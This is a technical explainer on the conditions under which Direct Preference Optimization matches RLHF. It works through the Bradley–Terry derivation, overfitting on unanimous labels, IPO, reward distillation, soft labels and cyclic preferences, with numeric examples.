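# When DPO stops matching RLHF: the Bradley–Terry assumption, the reference policy and the temperature β

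## How DPO is derived from RLHF, and what the derivation assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) presented it as a more direct way to get the result of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the established method for learning from such choices. RLHF trains a separate model to score answers, then trains the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score highly. DPO replaces both steps with a single supervised one, and a short derivation shows that the two methods have the same optimum. The algebra is correct, but it relies on assumptions about people's preferences, the data and the model. If one of them is false, DPO and RLHF can produce different models, or both can produce a model that people like less than another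 achievable one.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry model

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible answer y, and the user receives an answer sampled from that distribution. In reinforcement learning terms, these probabilities together are the model's policy. Because the model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, π(y|x) is a product of token probabilities and takes little compute to calculate for any particular answer.

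To collect preference data, developers sample two answers to a prompt and ask a person which is better. The preferred answer y_w (for "win") and the dispreferred answer y_l (for "lose") form a preference pair. Such comparisons are appealing largely because they are often easier to gather than expert-written answers.

People disagree with one another, so a theory of preferences has to deal in probabilities. The usual choice is the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a single number r, its reward, and sets

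P(y beats y') = σ(r(y) − r(y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal rewards each win half the time. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward answer wins 73% of comparisons, and with a gap of 2 it wins 88%. Equivalently, the reward gap is the logarithm of the odds that one answer beats the other. Because the predictions depend only on the gap, adding 5 to every reward doesn't change them.

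### The two stages of RLHF

RLHF starts with a model that developers have already trained on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning, and then proceeds in two stages. A frozen copy of this starting model serves as the reference policy, π_ref.

The first fits a reward model to the preference pairs. This is usually the same language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and training lowers the average of

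−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the pairs. That is ordinary classification: the loss is small when the reward model scores the preferred answer well above the other.

In the second stage the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so as to maximise

average of r(x, y) for y drawn from π − β KL(π‖π_ref).

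The second term penalizes the policy π for moving away from the reference policy π_ref. KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise, and it grows as π puts weight on answers that are rare under π_ref. The temperature β sets the weight of the penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to π_ref. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty, which is that the policy would otherwise drift into regions where the reward model is unreliable. Without the penalty, the policy would also tend to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

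This second stage is harder to run than the first because the policy must keep generating new answers while it trains, several large models must fit in memory at once, and developers must tune PPO's settings carefully.

### The derivation, step by step

DPO rests on the fact that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Fix one prompt and drop x from the notation. Writing out the KL term turns the objective into the average under π of

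r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

Now weight each answer's reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), so that high-reward answers gain and low-reward ones lose, and let Z be the sum of these weighted values over all answers. Dividing by Z makes them add up to 1, which gives a proper policy:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Substituting this definition back, the objective for any policy π becomes

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

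The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and reaches zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum of the RLHF objective, and the maximum is β log Z.

The formula is of little direct use for training, because Z is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^470 answers of a hundred tokens. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the sum by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

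r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Every answer to the prompt shares the same Z, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes the sum altogether:

r(y_w) − r(y_l) = β log(π*(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π*(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)).

The right-hand side contains four probabilities, all of them cheap to compute. It is convenient to write δ for a policy's log-probability margin, log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), which is positive when the policy favours the preferred answer. In this notation, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, use for the same derivation, the RLHF optimum satisfies

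δ of π* = δ of π_ref + (r(y_w) − r(y_l))/β.

RLHF thus takes the margin that the reference policy already had and adds the reward gap divided by β.

What remains is to put a trainable policy π in the place of π* and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood, meaning that training looks for the policy under which the observed choices are most probable. The DPO loss is the average over the preference pairs of

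−log σ(β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the reward model's score replaced by β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which is called the policy's implicit reward. DPO training therefore fits a reward model whose optimal policy is the network being trained, so no further search for that policy is needed.

A gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, weighting each pair by σ(implicit reward of y_l − implicit reward of y_w). At the start the policy equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has weight one half. Later, the weight is near zero for pairs the policy orders correctly by a wide margin and near one for pairs it orders wrongly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues report that a simpler loss without this weighting made the model degenerate, repeating the word "when"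 on summarization prompts.

The constant β log Z disappeared in the subtraction, and preference pairs cannot determine it because they contain no information about the general level of rewards. This does no harm, because two reward functions that differ by a constant for each prompt make the same predictions about comparisons and have the same optimal policy. Among all such functions, exactly one has Z = 1, and that one is the implicit reward. Replacing the reward model with a policy therefore rules out no pattern of Bradley–Terry preferences.

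### Three answers, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 2. People like C most, but the reference policy produces it least often.

With β = 1, the weighted values are 0.5e ≈ 1.36 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2e² ≈ 1.48 for C. They sum to Z ≈ 3.14, and dividing each by Z gives the RLHF optimum of about (0.43, 0.10, 0.47). Halving β to 0.5 doubles every exponent and moves the optimum much further from the reference policy.

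| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| True reward | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| Implicit reward, β = 1 | −0.14 | −1.14 | 0.86 |
| RLHF optimum, β = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| Implicit reward, β = 0.5 | −0.35 | −1.35 | 0.65 |

The implicit rewards differ from the true ones by β log Z, which is 1.14 at β = 1 and 1.35 at β = 0.5. The gaps between rewards are unchanged, and in both rows A is 1 above B and C is 2 above B. The two policies look very different but imply exactly the same predictions about comparisons, so preference data alone cannot determine β. The developer must decide how far the same preferences should move the policy from the reference.

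At β = 1, the probability of A falls from 0.50 to 0.43, although people choose it over B 73% of the time. The reward gap between A and B determines how the ratio of their probabilities changes, and this ratio rises by a factor of e, from 1.7 to 4.5. The probability of any one answer also depends on all the other answers.

DPO reaches the same policy directly from the preference labels. Suppose a very large number of people compare the responses, with each pair compared equally often. The DPO loss starts at log 2 ≈ 0.693, the value for giving each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred, and the lowest loss any policy can reach is about 0.510. The loss cannot reach zero because more than a quarter of people choose B over A, and no policy can predict which people will. A policy reaches the minimum only if its implicit reward gaps are 1, 1 and 2, and at β = 1 the only policy with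 those gaps is (0.43, 0.10, 0.47).

### The claims of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues concluded from the algebra that DPO implicitly optimises the same objective as existing RLHF algorithms, and loses no generality by doing without reinforcement learning. They also claimed that DPO is at least as effective as PPO-based RLHF, and tested this on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

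In the most controlled test, models continued film reviews, and a sentiment classifier served as the true reward. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO could use the classifier's scores. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In single-turn dialogue, DPO did about as well as sampling 128 answers and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The experimenters set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for the summaries, and hardly tuned it.

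These results support using DPO in practice more than they support its equivalence to RLHF. If two methods both reached the optimum of the same objective, they would trace the same curve of reward against KL divergence. DPO did better than PPO even when PPO had access to the true scores, so PPO had not found the optimum in those runs. The equivalence rests on the derivation and its assumptions.

### The assumptions

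The derivation assumes that a single Bradley–Terry reward explains the labels, and uses this assumption to turn a reward gap into the probability of a choice. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test for it. A Bradley–Terry reward exists if and only if, for every three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A are finite and sum to zero. The log-odds are finite only if no answer beats another every time. In the example, the three log-odds are 1, −2 and 1, which sum to zero. A consistent ranking is not enough to pass the test. If 73% of people choose C over A and 73% choose A over B, then 88% must choose C over B. A population in which only 75% did so would fail, even though it consistently ranks C first, A second and B third. Two-stage RLHF depends on the same assumption, since its reward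 model uses the same formula. A footnote in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) calls the assumption unreasonable for labels pooled from many raters, which large-scale training has to use.

The reference policy must give every answer some probability, and the data must compare the answers. The formula for π* multiplies reference probabilities, so an answer with zero probability under the reference policy also has zero probability under π*, whatever its reward. Rafailov and colleagues therefore require π_ref(y|x) to be above zero for all prompts and answers. Language models formally meet this condition because they give almost any string of tokens some tiny probability. The requirement on the data is harder to meet, because only answers that occur in a preference pair appear in the loss. Under Bradley–Terry, not every pair needs a label, since comparing A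 with B and B with C also determines the difference in reward between A and C. But a chain of comparisons has to connect all the answers, and for a language model nearly all of the 10^470 possible answers occur in no pair.

The standard recipe is to sample the pairs from the reference policy, so that the data at least contains the answers this policy tends to give. Rafailov and colleagues did not follow this recipe even in the first DPO experiments. Their summarization labels were for answers from a different, though similarly trained, model, and the answers in their dialogue data came from an unknown model. To reduce the mismatch in the dialogue task, they first fine-tuned a model on the preferred answers and used it as the reference.

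The derivation assumes that the policy class contains π*. The step that identifies π* as the optimum lets π range over every possible distribution, and the original proof is for a "general non-parametric policy class". Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, describe this as assuming a tabular policy, an idealised policy that can set the probability of each answer to each prompt separately. A neural network cannot do this, because it has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and answer, and a change that raises one probability moves many others. They prove that, in general, DPO finds the closest approximation to the true reward among the implicit rewards that the network can express. Closeness is measured on the predicted outcomes of comparisons, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If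 the network can express the true reward, the approximation is exact and the resulting policy is the RLHF optimum. Otherwise, the resulting policy depends on which pairs the developers collected. RLHF makes a similar assumption, that the reward model can represent the true reward.

Finally, the derivation assumes unlimited data and training that fully minimises the loss. With N comparisons, the gap between the observed and true shares of people who prefer one answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many labels. A training run can also stop well above the minimum loss, however much data it has. Wills and colleagues distinguish between the errors caused by a failure of Bradley–Terry, a model that is too small and a shortage of data. A larger network reduces the error from limited capacity but not the error from a failure of Bradley–Terry.

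Yang and colleagues argue for one more condition, that the RLHF optimum must give the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Whether it does depends on β and the reference policy.

### Two meanings of "equivalent"

"DPO is equivalent to RLHF" can mean either of two claims. The matching claim is that DPO yields the same policy as two-stage RLHF trained on the same preference pairs. The optimality claim is that DPO yields the best policy for people's true reward, meaning the one that maximizes the average true reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. The 2023 derivation supports both claims, because RLHF also reaches the best policy when all the derivation's assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, one claim can be true while the other is false.

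DPO can match RLHF under far fewer assumptions than the full list. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two match when the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, every optimisation runs to completion and DPO's optimum lies within the policy class. Under these conditions, fitting a reward model and fitting a policy by DPO are the same maximum-likelihood problem with different parameterisations, and the reinforcement learning stage only converts the reward model into the corresponding policy. The result holds for any number of labels and any choice of answers to compare. The proof also doesn't depend on where the labels came from, so human preferences need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

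With a small sample of labels, DPO and RLHF can produce the same policy without either producing the best one. Suppose ten people compare A with B in the example above and six choose A, which is unremarkable when the true share is 73%. A reward model fitted to these labels learns a gap of log(6/4) ≈ 0.41 instead of 1. At β = 1, reinforcement learning then moves the ratio of A to B from 1.7 to 2.5, and DPO on the same labels does too. Both fall short of the best policy's ratio of 4.5.

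The matching claim can also fail while the optimality claim holds. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measures both methods by the value of their policies under the true reward. With unlimited data, a reward model able to represent the true reward and a policy class that contains π*, both methods attain the best value. If the reward model is too weak but the policy class contains π*, DPO still attains the best value and RLHF can fall short. This is plausible in practice, since developers have paired reward models of 6 billion parameters with policies of 175 billion. If the reward model is adequate but the policy class is too limited, RLHF does better because it still finds the best policy that the network can express.

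The optimality claim also assumes that a true reward exists. If no Bradley–Terry reward fits people's choices, "best" in the sense just given is undefined, and we need another standard for judging a policy, such as how often people prefer its answers to those of another policy.

The right fix for a DPO failure therefore depends on which of the two claims is false. If DPO's policy differs from RLHF's and serves people less well, one possible fix is to return to the two-stage method. If both methods fail, the fix has to come from different data, a different objective or a different model of preferences.

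## Labels that all point one way

Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's chance of winning reaches 1 only as the gap between their rewards goes to infinity. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that DPO then gives B probability zero at any finite β, because the RLHF optimum moves the margin by the reward gap divided by β. Raising β from 0.1 to 100 to keep the policy near the reference therefore leaves the policy unchanged.

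The problem grows gradually as preferences approach unanimity. The reward gap is about 1.4 when A wins 80% of comparisons, 4.6 at 99% and 6.9 at 99.9%. A rise from 99% to 99.6% therefore counts for about as much as a rise from 50% to 73%, although hardly anyone would value the two improvements equally. The KL penalty has less effect as the gap grows.

### One label per pair

The labels on a given pair usually all agree, even though people rarely do. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that many practical datasets have only one label per pair, or at most a few. With one label, the observed win rate is 0 or 1 whatever people in general think, and adding labels only slowly reduces the chance that they all agree. If 80% of people prefer A, three labels all agree 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), five labels 33% of the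 time and ten labels 11%.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, the reference policy gives each probability 0.5, and β = 1. If 80% of people prefer A, the true reward gap is log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the RLHF optimum is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. But if every label collected favours A, the DPO loss simplifies to −log π(A). This loss starts at 0.69 and falls to 0.22 at the RLHF optimum and 0.01 at π(A) = 0.99. It keeps falling as π(A) approaches 1, so training passes the RLHF optimum with nothing in the loss to stop it there.

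If A has a reward of 1.39 and B has a reward of 0, the true optimum scores 0.92 on the RLHF objective. The end point, a policy that always answers A, scores only 0.69, the same as the untrained reference policy, because its extra KL penalty cancels the entire gain in reward.

Fisch and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the policy has a separate parameter for each answer. Every pair's implicit reward gap then grows without limit, for any β above zero. A real network shares parameters between pairs, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can limit the gaps, and the loss may reach its minimum while they are still finite. But a network with billions of parameters can often order every training pair correctly, and then it can always lower the loss further by widening the gaps.

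In their account, β affects how fast this drift happens but not where it ends. If gradient descent acts directly on the margin, the margin eventually grows in proportion to log(t)/β, where t is the number of steps. A larger β therefore slows the drift a great deal, so β can clearly affect a real training run that stops long before the limit.

### ΨPO and IPO

Azar and colleagues locate the fault in the use of log-odds as a reward. They define a broader family of objectives, called ΨPO, in which the policy maximises

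average of Ψ(P(y beats y')) for y drawn from π and y' drawn from μ − β KL(π‖π_ref).

μ is the policy that produced the answers in the data, and Ψ is any function that never decreases as the win probability q rises. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, then Ψ(P(y beats y')) is r(y) − r(y'). Averaging over y' leaves r(y) minus a constant, which recovers the RLHF objective. The log-odds have no upper limit, so they can outweigh any penalty.

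Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), sets Ψ(q) = q. An answer's reward is now its average win rate against answers drawn from μ. This lies between 0 and 1, so the optimum can't move any margin by more than 1/β. Like DPO, IPO trains directly on the pairs. Its loss is the average of

(δ of π − δ of π_ref − 1/(2β))²,

where δ is the log-probability margin. The DPO loss falls whenever the margin grows. The IPO loss rises again once the margin has moved by more than 1/(2β).

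That target comes from the case of two equally common answers, A and B. If A always beats B, A's average win rate is 3/4, because half the time A is compared with another copy of itself, which counts as half a win. B's average is 1/4, and dividing the gap of 1/2 by β gives the target. In the example, with β = 1, IPO raises the margin from 0 to 0.5 and stops there, giving A a probability of σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62 and B 0.38. As β grows, the policy approaches the reference.

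Even with unlimited labels, however, IPO doesn't reach the RLHF optimum, which gave A a probability of 0.8. If the labels split 80 to 20, the average target is (0.8 − 0.2)/2 = 0.3, and IPO gives A a probability of only 0.57.

| Policy (β = 1) | A | B | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| RLHF optimum, also DPO on labels split 80 to 20 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
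| DPO on labels that all favour A, in the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| IPO on labels that all favour A | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| IPO on labels split 80 to 20 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.79 |

IPO scores higher on the unrepresentative labels only because it stays too close to the reference policy for this reward in both cases. Lowering β to about 0.22 would bring it to 0.8 on the 80/20 labels, but no single β works for every pair, since differences in win rate aren't proportional to differences in log-odds. By design, IPO gives up the claim to match RLHF on the original reward and, as *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, optimises the RLHF objective with a different one. An answer's reward under IPO also depends on which other answers are sampled, because they affect its average win rate. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the IPO optimum as an explicit function of the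 preferences, the reference policy and the sampling.

Fisch and colleagues object that IPO can respond the wrong way to extra evidence. Suppose the labels have A beating B and B beating C. At β = 1 with a uniform reference policy, IPO puts A's margin over C at 1. Adding a label in which A beats C should strengthen the case for A, but the margin falls to 0.67. The lower figure is the correct IPO optimum for three answers that are compared equally often. The higher one arises because IPO's loss assumes that both answers in a pair are drawn independently from μ, and a dataset with no comparison of A and C breaks that assumption. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that the loss also restrains only the ratio between two answers, not the distance of each from the reference policy. IPO therefore has its own failures when coverage is poor.

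### From three answers to language models

Azar and colleagues tested their argument on bandit problems, where a policy chooses among a handful of answers with no prompt. In one, the data had a single label for each pair of three answers. A beat B and C, and B beat C. They trained a policy with one parameter per answer for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting ten times. DPO converged to always choosing A at every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, IPO's optimal policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23.

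They also argue that if an answer never wins a comparison, DPO drives its probability to zero. They expect this to be much more common in real data, where most answers appear once or twice. The dataset printed for this test contains only comparisons between A and B, one won by each. Those labels give DPO no reason to lower C's probability, so the dataset is presumably a misprint. The earlier test still shows the effect, since C loses both its comparisons there.

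A last test used four answers. The first beat the second 99% of the time, and the fourth beat each of the others 75% of the time. At β = 0.1, IPO favoured the fourth answer and DPO favoured the first, which Azar and colleagues attribute to the 99% win rate. This explanation is doubtful because, when every pair has the same number of labels, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their total wins, and the fourth answer has the most. DPO's choice must have come from the sample of labels or from the training run.

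For language models, the best evidence on this prediction comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third loss at seven values of β, and GPT-4 judged the summaries. With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. As Azar and colleagues would predict, IPO policies stayed closer to the reference at the same β and their quality declined less, with little or no decline in the largest model.

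The timing of the decline fits this argument less well. Many runs with a weak KL constraint performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Every pair is new during the first pass, so the model has not yet fitted the same labels repeatedly, and each training step follows, on average, the gradient of the population loss. Having one label per pair therefore can't explain such an early decline by itself. Either people's true preferences were close to unanimous on many pairs, or something else went wrong, such as a shift of probability towards answers that nobody had compared.

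### Does a reward model prevent the problem?

In theory, two-stage RLHF has the same flaw. When the labels are unanimous, its reward-model loss also keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite reward minimises it. Azar and colleagues' proof that DPO matches RLHF requires a finite minimiser, so it does not cover this case. Both methods move toward the policy that always answers A.

Azar and colleagues attribute RLHF's better record to developers underfitting the reward model. Regularization and limited training keep the model's reward gaps finite, so dividing by β has an effect again. In the example, a gap of 1.39 leads to a probability of 0.8 for A, but a gap of 5 leads to 0.993, so underfitting helps only if the gap stays reasonably small. Azar and colleagues don't test this account of common practice. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*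 (2024) also says that dropping the reward model removes an important source of regularization, but doesn't test the claim either.

This explanation doesn't require two training stages. In its theoretical analysis, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) fits RLHF's reward model with all rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum. It also bounds the implicit reward gaps in its own DPO-style method. Either limit keeps the policy's probabilities away from 0 and 1. If RLHF has a special advantage, it must be that an ordinary reward model learns better reward gaps than DPO does from the same labels.

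Fisch and colleagues' repair, reward distillation, allows a fairly direct test of this. They train a reward model on the preference pairs, score both answers in each pair, and then train the policy to reproduce the difference between the scores. The loss is the average of

(r(y₁) − r(y₂) − β log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) + β log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)))².

The method uses no reinforcement learning, and a developer can compute all the scores once before training. The target is finite and differs from pair to pair, whereas IPO sets the same target whether the preference is nearly tied or lopsided. If the pairs cover all possible answers and the policy can represent any distribution, minimizing this loss gives the RLHF optimum for that reward model. The method therefore restores the matching claim, but the optimality claim still depends on the reward model being right.

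In their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues used an "oracle" reward model both to relabel summaries and to judge the results. They built training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time, depending on the set. Distillation beat both DPO and IPO in the sets where the longer summary won half the time or less. In those sets, distilling from five reward models with different length biases generally worked best. Distilling from a single reward model worked best when the longer summary won more than 60% of the time.

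On dialogue data without an added bias, distillation's advantage over DPO nearly disappeared. Distillation from a single reward model beat the starting model in 65.6% of comparisons, and DPO beat it in 64.2%. When the two were compared directly, each won 48.2% of the time and the rest were ties. The five-model version did slightly better, beating DPO by 49.7% to 46.9%.

In the summarization runs, the reward models made about six passes over their data and the policies about five, which also counts against the idea that the reward models underfit simply because they trained for less time. Another variant added a penalty, KL(π_ref‖π), to the DPO loss, which gives the loss a finite optimum in the paper's simplified analysis, but it brought no benefit over distillation. A finite optimum is apparently not enough, and most of the gain seems to come from what a separate reward model learns about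 the answers.

RLHF also has its own form of over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) distinguishes DPO's overfitting to its labels from the problem in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new answers that the reward model scores too highly. An underfitted reward model protects against infinite reward gaps but can still score those new answers incorrectly.

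### Early stopping and soft labels

Since DPO passes through good policies before it reaches bad ones, a developer might stop training in time, but it is hard to know when. Barla and colleagues warn that the loss on held-out pairs is an unreliable guide because it is only loosely related to the quality of the model's answers. In the 2024 summarization experiments, Rafailov and colleagues also found no clear relation between a checkpoint's win rate and either its DPO loss or how accurately its implicit rewards ordered pairs. Judging sampled answers at several checkpoints takes more work but measures answer quality directly.

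*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes another approach, conservative DPO, which replaces the label with a soft label p, an estimate of the share of people who prefer y_w. The loss weights the pair by p in the recorded order and by 1 − p in the reverse order, and it is lowest when σ(implicit reward gap) equals p. In the two-answer example, a soft label of 0.8 gives the RLHF optimum exactly.

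A developer without such estimates can smooth every label by the same amount, say from 1 to 0.9. This makes the target gap log 9 ≈ 2.2 for every pair, however close the true preference is. IPO does something very similar. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that IPO amounts to classification with soft labels of σ(1/2) ≈ 0.62 and σ(−1/2) ≈ 0.38, and argues that the soft labels, not the squared loss, prevent the overfitting.

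Soft labels computed from a few votes can be as one-sided as hard ones, because three votes out of three still give an estimate of 1. *VPO* (2024) replaces the raw share of votes with a Bayesian estimate that accounts for the number of votes. If all win rates are equally likely beforehand, one vote gives an estimate of 0.67 and three unanimous votes give 0.8. This change improved both DPO and IPO on every measure in the paper's experiments.

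Even with better labels, the method with the right optimum doesn't always perform best. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* multiplies the implicit reward gap inside the DPO loss by 2p − 1, so that near-ties hardly affect training. This loss still has no finite minimum unless p is exactly 0.5. Yet with soft labels from an AI judge, the method produced better answers than conservative DPO, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. A synthetic problem with 100 answers suggests why. Its training data had a peak among low-reward answers, and by fitting the preferences accurately, conservative DPO left the most probable answer in that region. The RLHF objective requires such an accurate fit, but a benchmark that counts wins can favour a policy that moves further from the reference than that objective allows.

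*RE-PO* (2025) deals with disagreement between annotators directly, by estimating how reliable each annotator is and weighting the labels accordingly. On a dataset with 227 annotators, it raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 36.7% with plain DPO to 41.1%. A Mistral model improved from 28.8% to 31.8%. However, the method treats unusual judgements largely as mistakes, which poorly describes a question on which 20% of people sincerely disagree.

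Results from image classification suggest some caution about soft labels based on few votes. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared training on soft labels, the observed shares of votes, with training on individual votes, either cycling through them or sampling one per image on each pass. Individual votes worked better when each image had only a few votes, and the approaches did equally well with the full distribution of votes. Sampling a vote has the same expected loss as using the soft label, so the advantage must come from how training proceeds. It is an open question whether this advantage carries over to preference pairs.

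## Preferences that no single reward can describe

With more labels, observed win rates approach the true ones. But DPO and RLHF must still turn those win rates into rewards, and some sets of win rates don't match any reward function. In other cases, a reward function fits the labels perfectly but doesn't reflect what people want on average.

### A cycle among three answers

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 70% of comparisons. Each preference has log-odds of about 0.847, so the three sum to 2.54, but under a Bradley–Terry reward they must sum to zero. Models that derive choices from scores exclude such cycles from the start, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) considers their decisive disadvantage.

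A group's preferences can form a cycle even if every member ranks the answers consistently. If a third of people rank them A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. If everyone is consistent, the three win rates cannot all exceed two-thirds, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three results. A cycle with win rates of 70% therefore requires some people whose own choices fit no ranking. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) attributes such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons. Someone might choose A over B because it is more accurate, B over C because it is clearer and C over A because it is shorter.

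To see what a reward model learns from the cycle, set the derivative of its loss to zero. For every answer k this gives

sum over j of w_kj (p_kj − σ(r_k − r_j)) = 0,

where w_kj is the share of comparisons that pit k against j, and p_kj is the share of those that k wins. In words, the fitted rewards predict the right total number of wins for each answer, though they may be wrong about every individual pair.

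If each pair is equally common, every answer wins half its comparisons overall, so the best-fitting rewards are all equal. The optimal policy is then π_ref at any β, and training leaves the model where it started even though people have a clear preference on every pair. The loss stays at 0.693, while a predictor using the true win rates would reach 0.611.

If A is compared with B ten times as often as either other pair is compared, the fit matches that pair more closely at the expense of the other two. The rewards become about +0.36 for A, −0.36 for B and 0 for C. They imply that A beats B 67% of the time, which is nearly right. But they also imply that A beats C and C beats B 59% of the time, when the true figure is 30% in both cases.

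| Comparisons, A–B : B–C : C–A | Rewards of A, B, C | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 10 : 1 : 1 | 0.36, −0.36, 0 | 0.46, 0.22, 0.32 | 0.97, 0.00, 0.03 |
| 1 : 10 : 1 | 0, 0.36, −0.36 | 0.32, 0.46, 0.22 | 0.03, 0.97, 0.00 |
| 1 : 1 : 10 | −0.36, 0, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.32, 0.46 | 0.00, 0.03, 0.97 |

The policies in the table assume a uniform reference policy. Even if people's preferences stay the same, any of the three answers can become the one the policy gives most often, depending on which pair the developers collected the most comparisons for. In the second row at β = 0.1, the policy almost always gives A, but in 69% of comparisons people would prefer a policy that always gave C.

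Ordinary sampling can produce such uneven counts. If developers draw both answers of each pair from a model that produces A and B each ten times as often as C, the comparisons will be in the proportions 10 : 1 : 1.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves in general that, with unlimited data, the DPO optimum is the same for every way of sampling the answers if and only if the preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly. If they do, the true rewards satisfy the equation above whatever the weights, so the optimum does not depend on the sampling. Conversely, if nearly all the samples come from a single pair, the fitted reward gap must match that pair's log-odds. If the optimum never changes with the sampling, the same rewards must match every pair's log-odds, so the preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

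The study also finds that DPO's reward gaps tend to narrow when developers sample answers more evenly, or sample the lowest-scoring answer more often. The proof covers only small changes in sampling and relies on an approximation that requires large initial gaps. In the cycle, sampling evenly narrows the gaps to zero, but this is hardly a success because the rewards then don't distinguish between the answers.

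### Why RLHF fails in the same way

All of this also applies to RLHF, because its reward model is trained with the same loss function. If L(r) is the reward model's loss on the preference pairs and h(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) is a policy's implicit reward, then the policy's DPO loss is L(h).

Subtracting the constant β log Z from any reward r gives the implicit reward of a tabular policy, as in the derivation of DPO. This leaves L unchanged, because L depends only on reward gaps. DPO and reward-model training therefore minimize the same function over effectively the same set of rewards.

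Let r̂ be the minimiser and suppose that it is unique up to a constant. DPO's optimum has h = r̂ − β log Z, and solving for the policy gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r̂(y)/β) / Z.

RLHF's second stage reaches the same policy when it maximises r̂ minus the KL penalty. The argument does not depend on the true win rates, so it holds for any preferences, including cyclic ones. This result is the tabular case of the theorem by Swamy and colleagues.

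The solution is unique if every pair of answers occurs in the data and no answer always beats another. The second condition is needed because the loss for the unanimous labels in the previous section has no finite minimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* omits this condition from its uniqueness result.

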